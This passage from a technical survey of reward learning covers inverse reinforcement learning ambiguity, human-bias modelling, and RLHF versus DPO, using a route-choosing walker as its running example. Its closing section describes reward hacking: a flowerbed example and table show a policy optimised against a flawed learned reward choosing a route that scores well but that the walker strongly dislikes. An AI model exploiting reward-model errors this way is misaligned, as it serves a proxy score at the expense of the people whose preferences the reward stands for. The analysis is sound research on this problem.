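The second row includes an ambiguity that shaping doesn't cover. Suppose dew soaks the lawn on half of all mornings, and the walker can't see this from the fork. With w_t = 1, the walks imply an average grass penalty of 3.2. The penalty could be 3.2 every morning, or 1.2 when the grass is dry and 5.2 when it is wet. The walker would behave identically in both cases. But if the council drains the lawn so that it is always dry, a walker with the constant penalty still takes the pavement on 90% of mornings, while one whose penalty depends on the dew takes it on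 55%.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this ambiguity can be unlimited. If the new environment changes the probabilities of an action's outcomes, then for any average value, some reward that fits the old behaviour gives the action that value. The proof requires rewards that depend on the outcome of an action as well as the action itself. If the reward depended only on stepping onto the grass, it would be the same for wet and dry outcomes. But people generally care about outcomes, as the walker does about getting wet shoes.

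Comparisons do better here, because a rater can compare a dry crossing with a wet one directly. The rater's mistakes help, because an error-free rater reveals only that dry is better, while a Boltzmann-rational rater who chooses dry 98% of the time also reveals that it is better by about 4. The size of the difference matters when outcomes are uncertain. If someone ranks the dry lawn above the pavement and the pavement above the wet lawn, whether they would risk the lawn depends on how large those differences are. Skalse and colleagues point out that many other kinds of rater error wouldn't reveal these sizes. The advantage of noisy comparisons over error-free ones therefore depends on the Boltzmann rule being right.

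Demonstrations are enough for many purposes. If the environment stays the same and the machine only needs an optimal policy, nearly every data source that Skalse and colleagues study determines one. Two kinds of evidence can narrow down the reward more than either alone if each rules out rewards that the other allows. In a single environment, though, most kinds leave similar ambiguities about the reward, so it may be better to collect data from more than one environment.

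### Watching the same person in several environments

The roadworks can provide the missing evidence. If the walker takes the five-minute pavement on 55% of mornings, the machine can work out both weights from behaviour alone, without the earlier answers about an imaginary five-minute pavement. Cao and colleagues prove more generally that, for their noisy choosers, observing behaviour under the same reward in sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, determines the reward up to a constant.

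The environments must be sufficiently different. If the roadworks had added a minute to both routes, the difference in return would still have been w_g − w_t, and the machine would have learned nothing new. It may be hard to find varied enough environments for a real person, and two discount factors would be harder still, since nobody can simply tell the walker to care less about the future.

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked how quickly a learner could find the reward if it could choose the environments. They assume that the person behaves optimally and that the reward of each state lies between −1 and 1. Their algorithm works like a game of higher or lower:

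1. Set up a task in which the person can either stay in their starting state for ever or move to a reference state worth zero.
2. Add a known bonus or penalty to the starting state.
3. If the person stays, the state's reward plus the bonus must be at least zero. If the person leaves, it must be at most zero.
4. Adjust the bonus to halve the remaining range, and repeat.

The same tasks can test all the states at once. Ten demonstrations let the learner estimate every state's reward to within 0.001. More environments can therefore remove nearly all of the ambiguity, but few people would agree to tasks that require staying in one place forever.

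Amin and colleagues' other result applies more widely, because the learner no longer chooses the tasks. It keeps a set of rewards that could be the true one and acts on the reward at the set's centre. If its behaviour falls short of the best by more than ε, the person demonstrates the best behaviour, which rules out about half of the set. With d unknown reward parameters, the total number of such mistakes grows at most in proportion to d² ln(d/ε), however many tasks follow. The learner may never find the exact reward. For example, it can't do so if every task is the same, but in that case it only needs to copy the first demonstration.

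In practice, a limit on the number of mistakes is more useful than a guarantee of finding the reward. But it doesn't limit how harmful each mistake is, and it covers only mistakes the person notices. Amin and colleagues say that if a person doesn't notice that the machine did badly, it arguably shouldn't count as a mistake. This assumption helps the proof, but it is hard to accept when people can't easily check the machine's work.

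### The person who wants the opposite

So far, we have assumed that the machine is given a correct model of how the person chooses. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It describes a person by a reward R and a *planner* p, which turns rewards into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. The machine observes the behaviour p(R) and has to infer both p and R.

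Without further assumptions, observed behaviour does not narrow down the reward. Any reward fits the behaviour perfectly when paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always produces that behaviour. Whatever policy the machine then follows, there is a possible reward under which it loses at least half as much as the largest possible loss for any policy under any reward.

The obvious response is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. They show that three absurd explanations are always about as simple as possible:

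- The person has no preferences, and the planner outputs their behaviour regardless.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for whatever they do and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person gets −1 for whatever they do and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the *lowest* immediate reward.

Any explanation that fits, including the simplest, can be used to compute the behaviour by running its planner on its reward. A few more lines of code turn the behaviour into any of the three absurd explanations, so none of them can be much longer than the simplest explanation that fits.

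A planner that maximises R produces the same behaviour as one that minimises −R, and describing the second takes only two more minus signs. The walker's Boltzmann rule depends only on the reward divided by the temperature, so changing the weights from 1 and 3.2 to −1 and −3.2, and the temperature from 1 to −1, leaves every probability on every map the same. With these new values, the walker loves grass and long walks but tends to choose the option it likes less.

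Observing the walker in more environments therefore can't help, though it can with shaping. Asking the walker can't help either, because answers are behaviour too, and someone who reliably does the opposite of what they want will also reliably say the opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is considerably more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to include the size of every human bias. For example, it must include how far an irrelevant number changes what people will pay, and why this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The results assume a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the right answer is the shortest program.

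### Assumptions that data can't supply

Nobody seriously believes that people systematically pursue the opposite of what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann agree and don't consider the problem hopeless, but they argue that the belief that people don't do this can't come from observing behaviour. They call such beliefs *normative assumptions* and compare the problem to Hume's claim that what ought to be can't be derived from what is. People often agree when they judge each other's goals and mistakes, so they must share assumptions of this kind.

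Assuming that people are roughly rational rules out the backwards walker, but it doesn't settle more ordinary cases. The walker may take the pavement out of habit and be grateful to an app that suggested the lawn, or they may dislike wet shoes and find the suggestion annoying. The app should respond differently in these two cases, but the walker's behaviour can be identical. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and that individuals change their minds about which choices are rational. So even the walker's own judgement may depend on when and how somebody asks.

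One way to get more information is to look inside the decision-maker. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong poker hand against Bob and decides to call. She may want his money and think her hand is better, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think, from his confident play, that his hand is better. The two goals are exact opposites here, yet they lead to the same action. If Alice were a program, we could check whether she was estimating the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner. With a human Alice, we would first have to know what the signals in her brain represent.

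### Learning people's biases from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how well a reward can be inferred under weak assumptions about the demonstrator. They simulated demonstrators who collect rewards in small grid worlds. Some planned perfectly, while others looked only a few steps ahead, gave in to nearby temptations, or misjudged the risk of slipping. Each type had a precise and a noisy version, for twelve demonstrators in all. A neural network then had to learn how the demonstrator plans and use that to infer the reward.

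They tried two assumptions to get around Armstrong and Mindermann's result. In one version, they trained the network on 7,000 examples of behaviour with the true rewards attached, then used it to infer the rewards for 1,000 others. In the other, they gave it no true rewards, but first trained it to imitate a perfect planner and then trained the planner and the rewards together. The table gives the reward a machine would earn by acting on the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum.

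| How the learner models the demonstrator | Average of all twelve | Perfect demonstrator | Boltzmann-rational demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes perfection | 67.0 | 87.3 | 8.5 |
| Assumes the Boltzmann rule | 79.7 | 73.9 | 90.7 |
| Learns from examples with known rewards | 89.5 | 86.9 | 91.4 |
| Learns, starting from a perfect planner | 86.4 | 88.5 | 91.3 |
| Learns from scratch | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
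| Assumes perfection, with exact planning instead of a network | 71.9 | 98.1 | 8.7 |

On average, learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones. Learning from scratch failed completely, with a score of 2.6%, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. Yet when Shah and colleagues moved the walls, the version that learned from scratch predicted 72% of the perfect demonstrator's actions, compared with 64% for the version that started from a perfect planner. The 2.6% score was also the same for every demonstrator, so the network had probably learned to predict behaviour without using the reward, much like the planner that ignores its input.

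A human model can therefore predict people well without separating their goals from their mistakes. This is a reason to be cautious about prediction error, one of the measures Laidlaw and colleagues used to compare human models in Minecraft.

Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning a demonstrator's biases is much smaller than the loss from using a neural network as a planner, since exact planning recovered 98.1% from the perfect demonstrator. This is true when the exact model is right or nearly right. Exact planning also beat both learned versions for every *biased* demonstrator without noise, but it did worse on average because it failed badly with several of the noisy ones. In these small worlds, ignoring biases did much less harm than ignoring noise, probably because a biased demonstrator usually still reached the best square, and knowing that square was enough to do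 well. All the demonstrators were simulated, and the biases of real people may be more misleading.

Biases can even be informative. *Human irrationality* (2021), a paper on reward inference, gives an example in which a rational person avoids a hole whichever of two prizes they prefer, so their behaviour doesn't show their preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger prize, so a machine that knows about the optimism can learn more from the optimist than from the rational person.

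### How wrong can the human model be?

No model of human behaviour will ever be exactly right. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of psychology and cognitive science. It therefore matters whether a mostly accurate model gives a mostly accurate reward, or whether a slight error can ruin the result. Skalse and Abate derive exact conditions on how far behaviour may depart from each standard model before the inferences go wrong.

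Some errors matter more than others. If the machine assumes T = 1 for the walker when the true temperature is 2, it underestimates both weights by half, but their ratio is right, so it still recommends the best route on every map.

Other errors are tolerable only on the old map. With two routes, the Boltzmann rule assigns the higher reward to the more frequent choice, so the machine ranks them correctly as long as the walker usually picks the better one, whatever causes the exceptions. Its estimate of the difference in reward is much less reliable. If the walker takes the pavement on 99.9% of mornings, the machine infers a difference of 6.9, but at 99% it infers 4.6. If the extra exceptions are due to absent-mindedness, the machine underestimates the preference by a third, which can lead to a bad recommendation when it later weighs grass against something new.

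A wrong assumption about beliefs can be worse. Suppose the walker hasn't noticed that the roadworks make the pavement route longer, and still takes that route on 90% of mornings. A machine that assumes the walker knows will set w_g − 3w_t equal to w_g − w_t and conclude that w_t = 0. It would then send the walker on an hour's detour to avoid one minute of grass. The second environment was supposed to reveal the reward, but it introduced a serious error because the machine was wrong about one belief.

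*The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, an essay introducing this line of research, argues that IRL may be feasible if errors in the reward stay in proportion to errors in the human model, and that researchers should probably give up on it if they don't. IRL would be very useful if it worked, because behaviour is far more plentiful than human judgements. Experiments cited by Skalse and Abate confirm that wrong human models can cause large errors in the reward, but also that improving the models reduces those errors. The second finding is encouraging, though it doesn't establish how good a model needs to be.

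### Acting without settling on one reward

A machine may be able to manage without finding the right reward. Most methods pick one reward that fits the data and act as if it were true. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose keeping the whole set F of rewards that fit. The machine then chooses the option x with the smallest worst-case loss:

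$$x^* = \arg\min_{x}\; \max_{r \in F}\; L(r, x)$$

L(r, x) is the loss from choosing x if r is the true reward. The worst-case loss of the best choice measures how uninformative the data is for that use.

Suppose the machine is recommending a route during the roadworks, given only that w_g − w_t = 2.2 and that w_t is between 0.5 and 2. Always recommending the pavement could lose up to 1.8 per morning, and always recommending the shortcut up to 1.2. The best choice is to recommend the pavement on 40% of mornings, which limits the average loss to 0.72. If that loss is too high, the machine needs more data.

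Once the footbridge opens, there is a route that takes two and a half minutes and crosses no grass. It is better than both other routes for *every* weight in the set, so the worst-case loss from recommending it is zero. The machine can therefore recommend the bridge from the same walks that were too ambiguous for choosing between the old routes.

This is a better way to think about identifiability than asking whether the data singles out one reward. Lazzati and Metelli also give an efficient algorithm for one use, judging which of two policies is better and by how much. The guarantee holds only if the set of rewards that fit the data contains the true one, and a wrong model of the human can exclude it. Assuming only that the demonstrator is within some distance of optimal allows for some error, but it makes the set larger and the machine more cautious, and somebody has to choose the distance.

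### Does RLHF avoid the problem?

RLHF avoids some of this ambiguity because developers can ask about outcomes that never occur in practice, and the rater sees both options. Shaping also becomes harmless when a language model's whole answer counts as a single action. If the potential at the end is zero, shaping subtracts the same amount, Φ(x), from the reward of every answer to prompt x, so it can't affect which answer is best. Φ(x) is the constant for each prompt that cancelled in the derivation of DPO.

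RLHF still has to separate goals from mistakes, but now in its model of the rater. As the research agenda points out, RLHF assumes that labels reflect the true reward apart from Boltzmann noise. If raters tend to choose the longer of two answers, they may want more detail, or they may be mistaking length for quality. In both cases, Bradley–Terry treats the tendency as part of what they want, just as an IRL method might treat the walker's habit as a dislike of grass. The equivalent of the backwards person is a rater who reliably picks the answer they like less.

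Still, the assumptions about raters are easier to defend. A walker has to know the map, plan ahead and remember the roadworks, while a rater only has to recognise the better of two answers. Developers can also mix in questions with known answers to measure the raters' errors, much as Shah and colleagues' network learned from examples with known rewards. This is straightforward for arithmetic, but a letter of apology has no answer key, and raters may make different kinds of mistakes on the two tasks.

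### What would settle the question

The most useful theoretical result would be a bound on how much a machine can lose in a new environment, given how far people's behaviour departs from the machine's model of it. Skalse and Abate's conditions provide part of this. Researchers would also have to measure whether people's departures from the standard models fall within the limits.

An experiment could test the same thing more directly. Researchers would pay people according to a known reward function, such as a bonus for each minute saved and a fine for each minute on grass. They would record the participants' choices on one map and then on several, infer the reward using different models of how people choose, and measure how much true reward a planner loses by using each inferred reward on new maps. The same people would also spend an equal amount of time comparing routes, to allow a fair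 test of whether behaviour or judgement reveals the reward better.

If losses on the new maps were small even with crude human models, the theoretical ambiguity would matter little for tasks of this kind. If losses stayed large even with models that predict behaviour well, as in the from-scratch version of Shah and colleagues' experiment, better prediction alone would not fix IRL. However, participants who are paid by a formula know exactly what they want, so the results might not apply to people who are still working out their preferences.

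## Does a separate reward function generalise better than a policy?

Copying what a person does is usually easier than inferring their reward function, so inferring it is worthwhile only if it has advantages over copying. Since Ng and Russell, the case for inferring rewards has rested on two claims. The first is that a reward function should still apply when the environment changes, as it did when the footbridge opened. The second is that a machine that has inferred the goal may achieve it better than the person who demonstrated it.

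### New environments and poor teachers

Fu, Luo and Levine tested the first claim in 2018 with adversarial IRL, the variant of GAIL that produces a usable reward. They learned a reward from demonstrations of a simulated four-legged robot running forwards, then disabled and shrank two of its legs so that the old gait no longer worked. On the altered body, a policy copied from the demonstrations scored about −59, a policy trained there with the learned reward scored about 130, and one trained there with the true reward scored about 316.

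The transfer worked only when the learned reward depended on the robot's state alone. When it could also depend on the action, the score fell to about −41. A reward for moving a particular leg can include credit for where that movement used to take the robot, and this credit is wrong once the body changes. The comparison favoured the learned reward, because the copied policy was not trained on the new body.

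In 2019, Brown and colleagues tested the second claim with T-REX, a method that takes poor demonstrations ranked from worst to best, fits a reward function to the ranking with the Bradley–Terry loss, and trains a policy on that reward. On Atari games and simulated robots, the policy often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration.

Suppose a visitor makes the walker's trip three times by roundabout routes. The walks take 6, 5 and 4 minutes, with 2, 1.5 and 1 minutes on grass, and a resident ranks the last one best. A clone can at best copy the four-minute walk. But any reward that penalises time, grass or both explains the ranking, and the footbridge scores higher than all three walks under every such reward. The ranking isn't enough to tell whether the pavement is better than the shortcut, because the visitor's better walks both took less time and crossed less grass.

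T-REX gets its extra information from the ranking of demonstrations, which makes it related to RLHF. Ordinary IRL has no ranking and treats the demonstrations as close to optimal, so the reward function it learns is unlikely to favour behaviour much better than what was demonstrated.

### A reward read from a cloned policy

Even without a ranking, a machine can improve on a demonstrator's clone. The clone may have learned the right behaviour and still fail because its small errors compound, and practice can correct them. Practice requires a reward, and Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, take theirs from a clone. They use coherent soft imitation learning, which Watson and colleagues proposed in 2023. It defines the reward as

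$$\tilde r(s,a) = \alpha \ln \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{p(a \mid s)}$$

where π is the cloned policy, p gives every action the same probability, and α sets the scale. This is DPO's policy-encoded reward with a uniform reference. In situations that the demonstrations cover, the demonstrator's actions earn a positive reward and other actions a negative one. The clone's network reverts to p in unfamiliar situations, so everything there earns zero. The robot therefore does better by getting back to familiar ground, which cloning alone doesn't teach.

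Scherer and colleagues started with pi-0.5, a large robot control model trained by imitation. They left it unchanged and averaged its actions with those of a small second policy, which practised with the clone's reward. The combination succeeded at least 90% of the time on five of six simulated manipulation tasks. On a threading task, success rose from 14% to 92%, although training pi-0.5 on ten times as many demonstrations had not helped. On a long assembly task, practice brought no significant progress.

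They also had a real robot arm push a cube along a track. It became nearly perfect after about 28 minutes of practice, while pi-0.5 reached about 50% when trained on a similar amount of extra demonstration data. Rival methods that trained with a simple success signal often lost much of the clone's skill early in training, but the best of these, ResFit, matched the new method on three simulated tasks and beat it on one.

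A reward computed from a clone can improve on the clone because the demonstrations supply the goal, and the robot learns through practice which of its actions lead back to the demonstrated behaviour. The simulator also helped a little by ending each attempt when the robot succeeded. But the method can't correct the demonstrator's judgement, and Scherer and colleagues warn that it will reinforce faults such as hesitation.

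The robots practised on the same tasks people had demonstrated, so these experiments don't test transfer. There is good reason to doubt that such a reward would transfer to an environment where actions have different effects. Like the rewards Cao and colleagues derived from noisy choosers, it is at best the true reward plus shaping, and the shaping includes the expected value of the next state in the old environment. The reward read from a clone of the walker is 2.2 higher for the pavement, and still is after roadworks lengthen that route to five minutes. A learner that uses it will therefore take the pavement on 90% of mornings, just as the clone would, while the walker, with weights of 1 and 3.2, would do so on 55%.

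This difficulty doesn't arise for language models, because adding a word to a text always has the same effect and only the prompts and answers are new. The remaining questions are whether a separate reward model judges new answers better than a policy trained on the same comparisons, and whether using it leads to a better policy.

### Why a separate reward model should make no difference

A reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it was trained on, so its scores for new answers are extrapolations from those comparisons. Yet several research groups have found that training a policy with a reward model works better than training it on the comparisons directly. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that the two approaches give the same result under ideal conditions.

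The argument is simplest without a reference model. Any policy π defines a reward, r(x,y) = ln π(y|x). Suppose the reward model can represent exactly the rewards that policies define in this way. Then:

1. Direct training chooses the policy π̂ whose reward, ln π̂, best predicts the comparisons.
2. RLHF chooses the reward that best predicts the comparisons. It searches the same set, so it finds r̂ = ln π̂.
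3. RLHF then looks for the policy that earns the most reward plus a bonus for randomness. The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(r̂), which is π̂. These probabilities already add up to 1, so RLHF ends with the same policy as direct training.

For the walker, the fitted rewards would be ln 0.9 for the pavement and ln 0.1 for the shortcut, and the best policy under those rewards takes the pavement on 90% of mornings. The proof assumes perfect optimisation but holds for any amount of data. Swamy and colleagues prove a similar result with a reference model, if the ideal solutions are among the available policies.

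### The gap that remained

They then trained Pythia language models to summarise Reddit posts, keeping everything as close to these conditions as they could. The reward model and the policy started from the same fine-tuned model and learned from the same comparisons. Even the loss was the same, because they used DPO for both approaches:

- **Direct training** applied DPO to the human comparisons.
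- **Two-stage training** had the policy write 25 summaries of each post. The reward model ranked them, and DPO then trained the policy to prefer the top summary to the bottom one.

Two-stage training still beat direct training when GPT-4o was the judge. It also improved a policy that had already been through direct training, without any new human judgements. The approaches differed by 10 to 12 percentage points in win rate, and this gap stayed about the same when the researchers used smaller fractions of the data. To check that the result didn't depend on GPT-4o's judgements, they also measured the training objective, which the second stage improved too.

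Swamy and colleagues considered several explanations and found reasons to doubt that any of these four could account for the whole gap:

| Possible explanation | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|
| A policy's own answers provide new information | The reward model that scores them learned from the original comparisons |
| Two-stage training keeps the policy closer to the reference model | Both approaches used the same penalty, and in earlier studies an extra KL penalty did not bring DPO level |
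| Two-stage training is an easier optimisation problem | The loss was the same, and nearly tripling the number of prompts in the second stage barely helped |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | The second stage still helped when all the comparisons came from one model's answers |

Better generalisation to unfamiliar answers can't be the root of the difference between separate reward models and rewards encoded in a policy. When the researchers had different reward models pick the best of several summaries, the separate reward model picked best, followed by a policy-encoded reward without a reference model, and then by DPO's usual reward. The order was the same on held-out comparisons similar to the training data.

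The reward encoded in the DPO policy could also pick out better-than-average summaries from that policy's samples. As with the robots, the reward contained useful information that the policy's ordinary behaviour didn't reflect. Part of the benefit of two-stage training may therefore come from sampling and selection, whether the reward is separate or encoded in the policy.

### Is checking easier to learn than generating?

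Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that a good reward is often simpler than a good policy. A learner can judge a route through a maze by checking whether it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but to walk through the maze it has to know the right turn at every junction. Ng and Russell made much the same argument for IRL, but they had in mind a small set of possible rewards, whereas Swamy and colleagues consider a reward model as large as the policy.

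The explanation therefore also has to assume that large networks can learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones. If so, the first stage of RLHF finds a fairly simple reward, and the second stage searches only among policies that are best for simple rewards, whereas DPO has to search among all policies.

DPO doesn't necessarily find the same simple reward, even though every policy encodes one, because a policy encodes its reward one word at a time. The score it gives the next word has to reflect how good the rest of the answer is likely to be, which makes that score closer to Q from IRL, the expected return after an action, than to a reward. Finding the best policy for a reward requires reinforcement learning, but the reverse step only requires taking a logarithm.

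In the summarising task, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked summaries about as well as one of the same size, which suggests that judging summaries is indeed fairly simple. Swamy and colleagues then made two changes that should remove the advantage of two-stage training:

- **They made generating easier.** With summaries of only two words, there is hardly anything to plan. The second stage improved the win rate by about 1 percentage point at most.
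- **They made checking harder.** They replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a score for how many words a summary shares, in order, with a person's summary of the same post. A perfect checker would need to have that person's summary, and could then simply copy it. The second stage brought no improvement.

The predictions were correct, but both results have other possible explanations. Two-word summaries leave little room for any method to improve. With ROUGE-L, no reward model can determine what somebody wrote about a post outside its training data, so the second stage may have failed because its reward model was poor. The favoured explanation also implies that the gap would disappear with enough data. The gap stayed steady in these experiments, which is compatible with that explanation only if the dataset was far too small to close the gap, so this prediction remains untested.

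### Changing only how the reward is read

Razin and colleagues, whose two kinds of reward model differ only in how they compute the reward, looked for the reason that the policy-encoded kind ranks answers less accurately. Their explanation is that policy-encoded rewards depend more on the particular words in an answer. Suppose a model must answer "Which way should I go?" with one word, and starts with a 25% probability for each of "pavement", "footpath", "lawn" and "grass". The training data contains only the judgement that "pavement" is better than "lawn". If we hold the model's internal representation of the prompt fixed, a training step raises the raw score of "pavement" and lowers that of "lawn" by the same amount. With a change of 1 in each, the probabilities become:

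| Answer | Before | After | Policy-encoded reward, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavement | 25% | 53% | 0.76 |
| Footpath | 25% | 20% | −0.24 |
| Grass | 25% | 20% | −0.24 |
| Lawn | 25% | 7% | −1.24 |

"Footpath" means nearly the same as the preferred answer, but its reward has fallen because some of its probability moved to "pavement". It is also tied with "grass", and more training on the same pair won't break the tie. Razin and colleagues prove more generally that, with one-word answers and fixed representations, a policy-encoded reward ranks unseen words no better than chance, however long training continues.

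A separate reward model uses the same internal representations differently. If training changes only its final linear layer, an answer's score rises when its representation is more similar to that of the better training answer than to that of the worse one:

$$\Delta r(\text{new answer}) \propto h_{\text{new}} \cdot (h_{\text{better}} - h_{\text{worse}})$$

Here h is the vector the language model uses to represent a prompt and answer. Language models tend to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings, so training that raises the score of "pavement" should also raise the score of "footpath".

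The theory's assumptions are restrictive, but the effect also appeared in experiments that trained the whole network on longer answers. In one experiment, the better answers agreed with a statement and the worse ones disagreed. Both kinds of reward model ranked the original answers perfectly. When Razin and colleagues paraphrased the answers, the separate reward models were still right every time, but the policy-encoded ones were right about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing. Training had therefore made the policy-encoded models rank most of the paraphrases in the wrong order.

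Results on ordinary datasets were less extreme:

| Training data | Test data | Separate reward | Policy-encoded reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Similar chat | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | Similar mathematics | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another dataset | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

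*Percentage of pairs ranked correctly, averaged over six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Guessing would give 50%.*

Separate rewards did better than policy-encoded rewards when the wording changed, but the same or worse when the subject changed. The result in the third row is a serious problem for any general claim that separate rewards generalise better, and Razin and colleagues leave its cause open. They classify the fifth row as a change in wording, which is debatable because two mathematics datasets can differ in other ways.

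Their account does offer an explanation for the difference that Swamy and colleagues found on familiar data. New answers to similar prompts usually express familiar ideas in different words, so the wording changes somewhat even in an ordinary test set.

Besides differing in accuracy, the separate reward models score good and bad answers further apart, relative to the overall spread of scores. Some of the same researchers had earlier found that a larger relative gap makes reinforcement learning easier.

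Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, found a similar difference when they varied the prompts. They had language models write four answers to each question, each in a different style, and prompts that each called for one of those styles. Of two models based on Llama 3.1 8B and the Tulu 3 training recipe, the separate reward model chose correctly between pairs of answers 62.7% of the time and the DPO model 55.4%. When picking the best of four answers, where guessing would give 25%, they scored 39.3% and 31.1%. These are released models, so their training may have differed in ways other than how the reward is computed. The results agree with those of Razin and colleagues but are weaker evidence about the cause.

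### Checking without being able to generate

Razin and colleagues also tested whether policy-encoded rewards are less accurate because the policy has to learn to generate good answers as well as recognise them. They used Hamiltonian cycles, round trips that visit every point in a network exactly once. Checking a proposed cycle is easy, but finding one is hard in general. Each training pair contained a valid cycle and an invalid one.

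On new networks, the reward encoded in the policy ranked 99.3% of pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for the separate reward. But the policy itself generated no valid cycles, even for the networks in its training data.

A policy can rank answers correctly yet rarely produce a correct one, because the reward it encodes measures how much an answer's probability has changed from the starting policy. Razin and colleagues prove that a policy can score every correct answer at least δ above every incorrect one while raising the total probability of correct answers by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). If δ/β is 3, the factor is about 20. A policy that started with a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a correct answer could then rank answers perfectly while its chance of producing a correct one rose to no more than about one in 50 million.

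The result contradicts part of Swamy and colleagues' explanation. They argue that policy-encoded rewards rank less accurately because a policy has to learn something more complex than a separate reward function does. But this policy learned to rank cycles without learning to generate them, so the difficulty of generating can't be a general reason for poor ranking.

Razin and colleagues' result doesn't refute the claim that RLHF generates better answers than DPO because it searches only among policies that suit a simple reward. They accept that this may be true, and their experiment shows that a policy can fit comparisons almost perfectly and still never produce a valid cycle, which was the task. They didn't test whether RLHF would have done better. It might not have, because there would have been no valid cycles to reward.

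### Other faults in DPO, and attempts to repair them

*Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) proves another limitation of DPO and similar methods. Under mild assumptions, if such a method improves a policy on prompts where the reference model is poor, it must make the policy worse on prompts where the reference model is ideal, meaning that its answers reflect people's preferences in the right proportions.

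Suppose the reference policy takes the pavement on 90% of mornings, as the walker does, and the comparisons also favour the pavement by 90 to 10. With β = 1, DPO multiplies the reference policy's odds of 9 to 1 by 9, giving odds of 81 to 1, so the new policy takes the pavement on 98.8% of mornings.

However, RLHF with the same reward and the same β has the same best policy, so it would also move from 90% to 98.8%, and the change is not an argument for a separate reward model. The change is a fault if the aim is to match the variety in people's choices, but an improvement if the aim is to choose the better route as often as possible. Hu and colleagues propose losses that avoid the problem without any reward model, separate or encoded, and report higher win rates than DPO-type methods.

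Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, point to a mismatch between DPO's reward and the way language models write. The reward weights every word's contribution equally, but a bad opening can spoil everything that follows. To correct this, they cut the longer answer in each pair to the length of the shorter one before training. Because pairs end at different lengths, the model should learn to prefer good openings as well as good complete answers. In their tests, the cut rarely changed which answer was better.

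This small change helped some models much more than others:

| Starting model | Win rate adjusted for length (AlpacaEval 2) | Win rate on difficult prompts (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 12.9 → 24.7 | 11.2 → 14.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 16.9 → 28.4 | 18.6 → 25.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 65.9 → 70.4 | 36.3 → 29.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruct | 78.4 → 79.7 | 61.2 → 61.7 |

*Percentages for ordinary DPO, then for DPO with shortened answers. "Base" models had only simple fine-tuning beforehand, and "instruct" models had already been through their developers' full training.*

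The gains for base models suggest that at least some of DPO's weakness is easy to repair without a separate reward. But the cut also made the models' answers shorter. For both instruct models, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate without length adjustment fell, so it is unclear how much of their improvement came from better openings. Xiao and colleagues didn't test whether the repaired rewards cope better with paraphrases.

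### An experiment to separate the explanations

The two leading explanations make different predictions, and Hamiltonian cycles are a good way to test them because one can make cycles easier or harder to find without changing how to check them. In a ten-point network, about 90% of random orderings are valid cycles if 99% of the pairs of points are connected, compared with about 1 in 165 if 60% are connected. In both cases, checking means looking up ten connections. If each network is written as a table of all its pairs, prompts and answers would also stay the same length, unlike in the two-word summaries.

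A cycle also has natural paraphrases, since it can be written starting from any point and in either direction. Researchers could train some models on one version of each cycle and others on many versions. They would compare direct training with two-stage training, using both separate and policy-encoded rewards in the second stage. For each model, they would measure how well it ranks cycles and how often it generates a valid one.

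If the difference comes mainly from surface wording, training on many versions should remove most of the separate reward's advantage for both kinds of network. If it comes mainly from the difficulty of generating answers, two-stage training should keep its advantage even after training on many versions, and the advantage should be larger for networks with fewer connections. If policy-encoded rewards worked as well as separate ones in the second stage, the benefit would come from practice and selection, and a separate reward model would be unnecessary. The starting policy would have to find a valid cycle occasionally for any reward to help it. The researchers would also need to repeat the test on a task such as summarising, where good answers differ in more ways than their starting point and direction.

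## What happens when a reward is optimised hard?

Tests of ranking accuracy mostly use answers written without regard to the reward model. But training pushes a policy towards whatever scores highest, including answers that score highly only because of errors in the reward model. A reward model that ranks ordinary answers well can therefore be a poor training target.

Suppose the walker's map has a fourth route, which cuts through the neighbour's flowerbed and takes a minute and a half. The walker would mind this as much as ten extra minutes of walking, so its true reward is −11.5. The learned reward has only the weights for time and grass (1 and 3.2), so it gives the flowerbed −1.5, the best score of any route. The reference policy takes the pavement on 89% of mornings, the shortcut on 10%, the bridge on 0.9% and the flowerbed on 0.1%. The table gives the best policy under RLHF's penalised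 objective as the penalty β gets weaker:

| β | Mornings through the flowerbed | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.1% | −3.21 | −3.22 |
| 1 | 0.5% | −3.01 | −3.06 |
| 0.5 | 2% | −2.96 | −3.17 |
| 0.25 | 30% | −2.53 | −5.50 |
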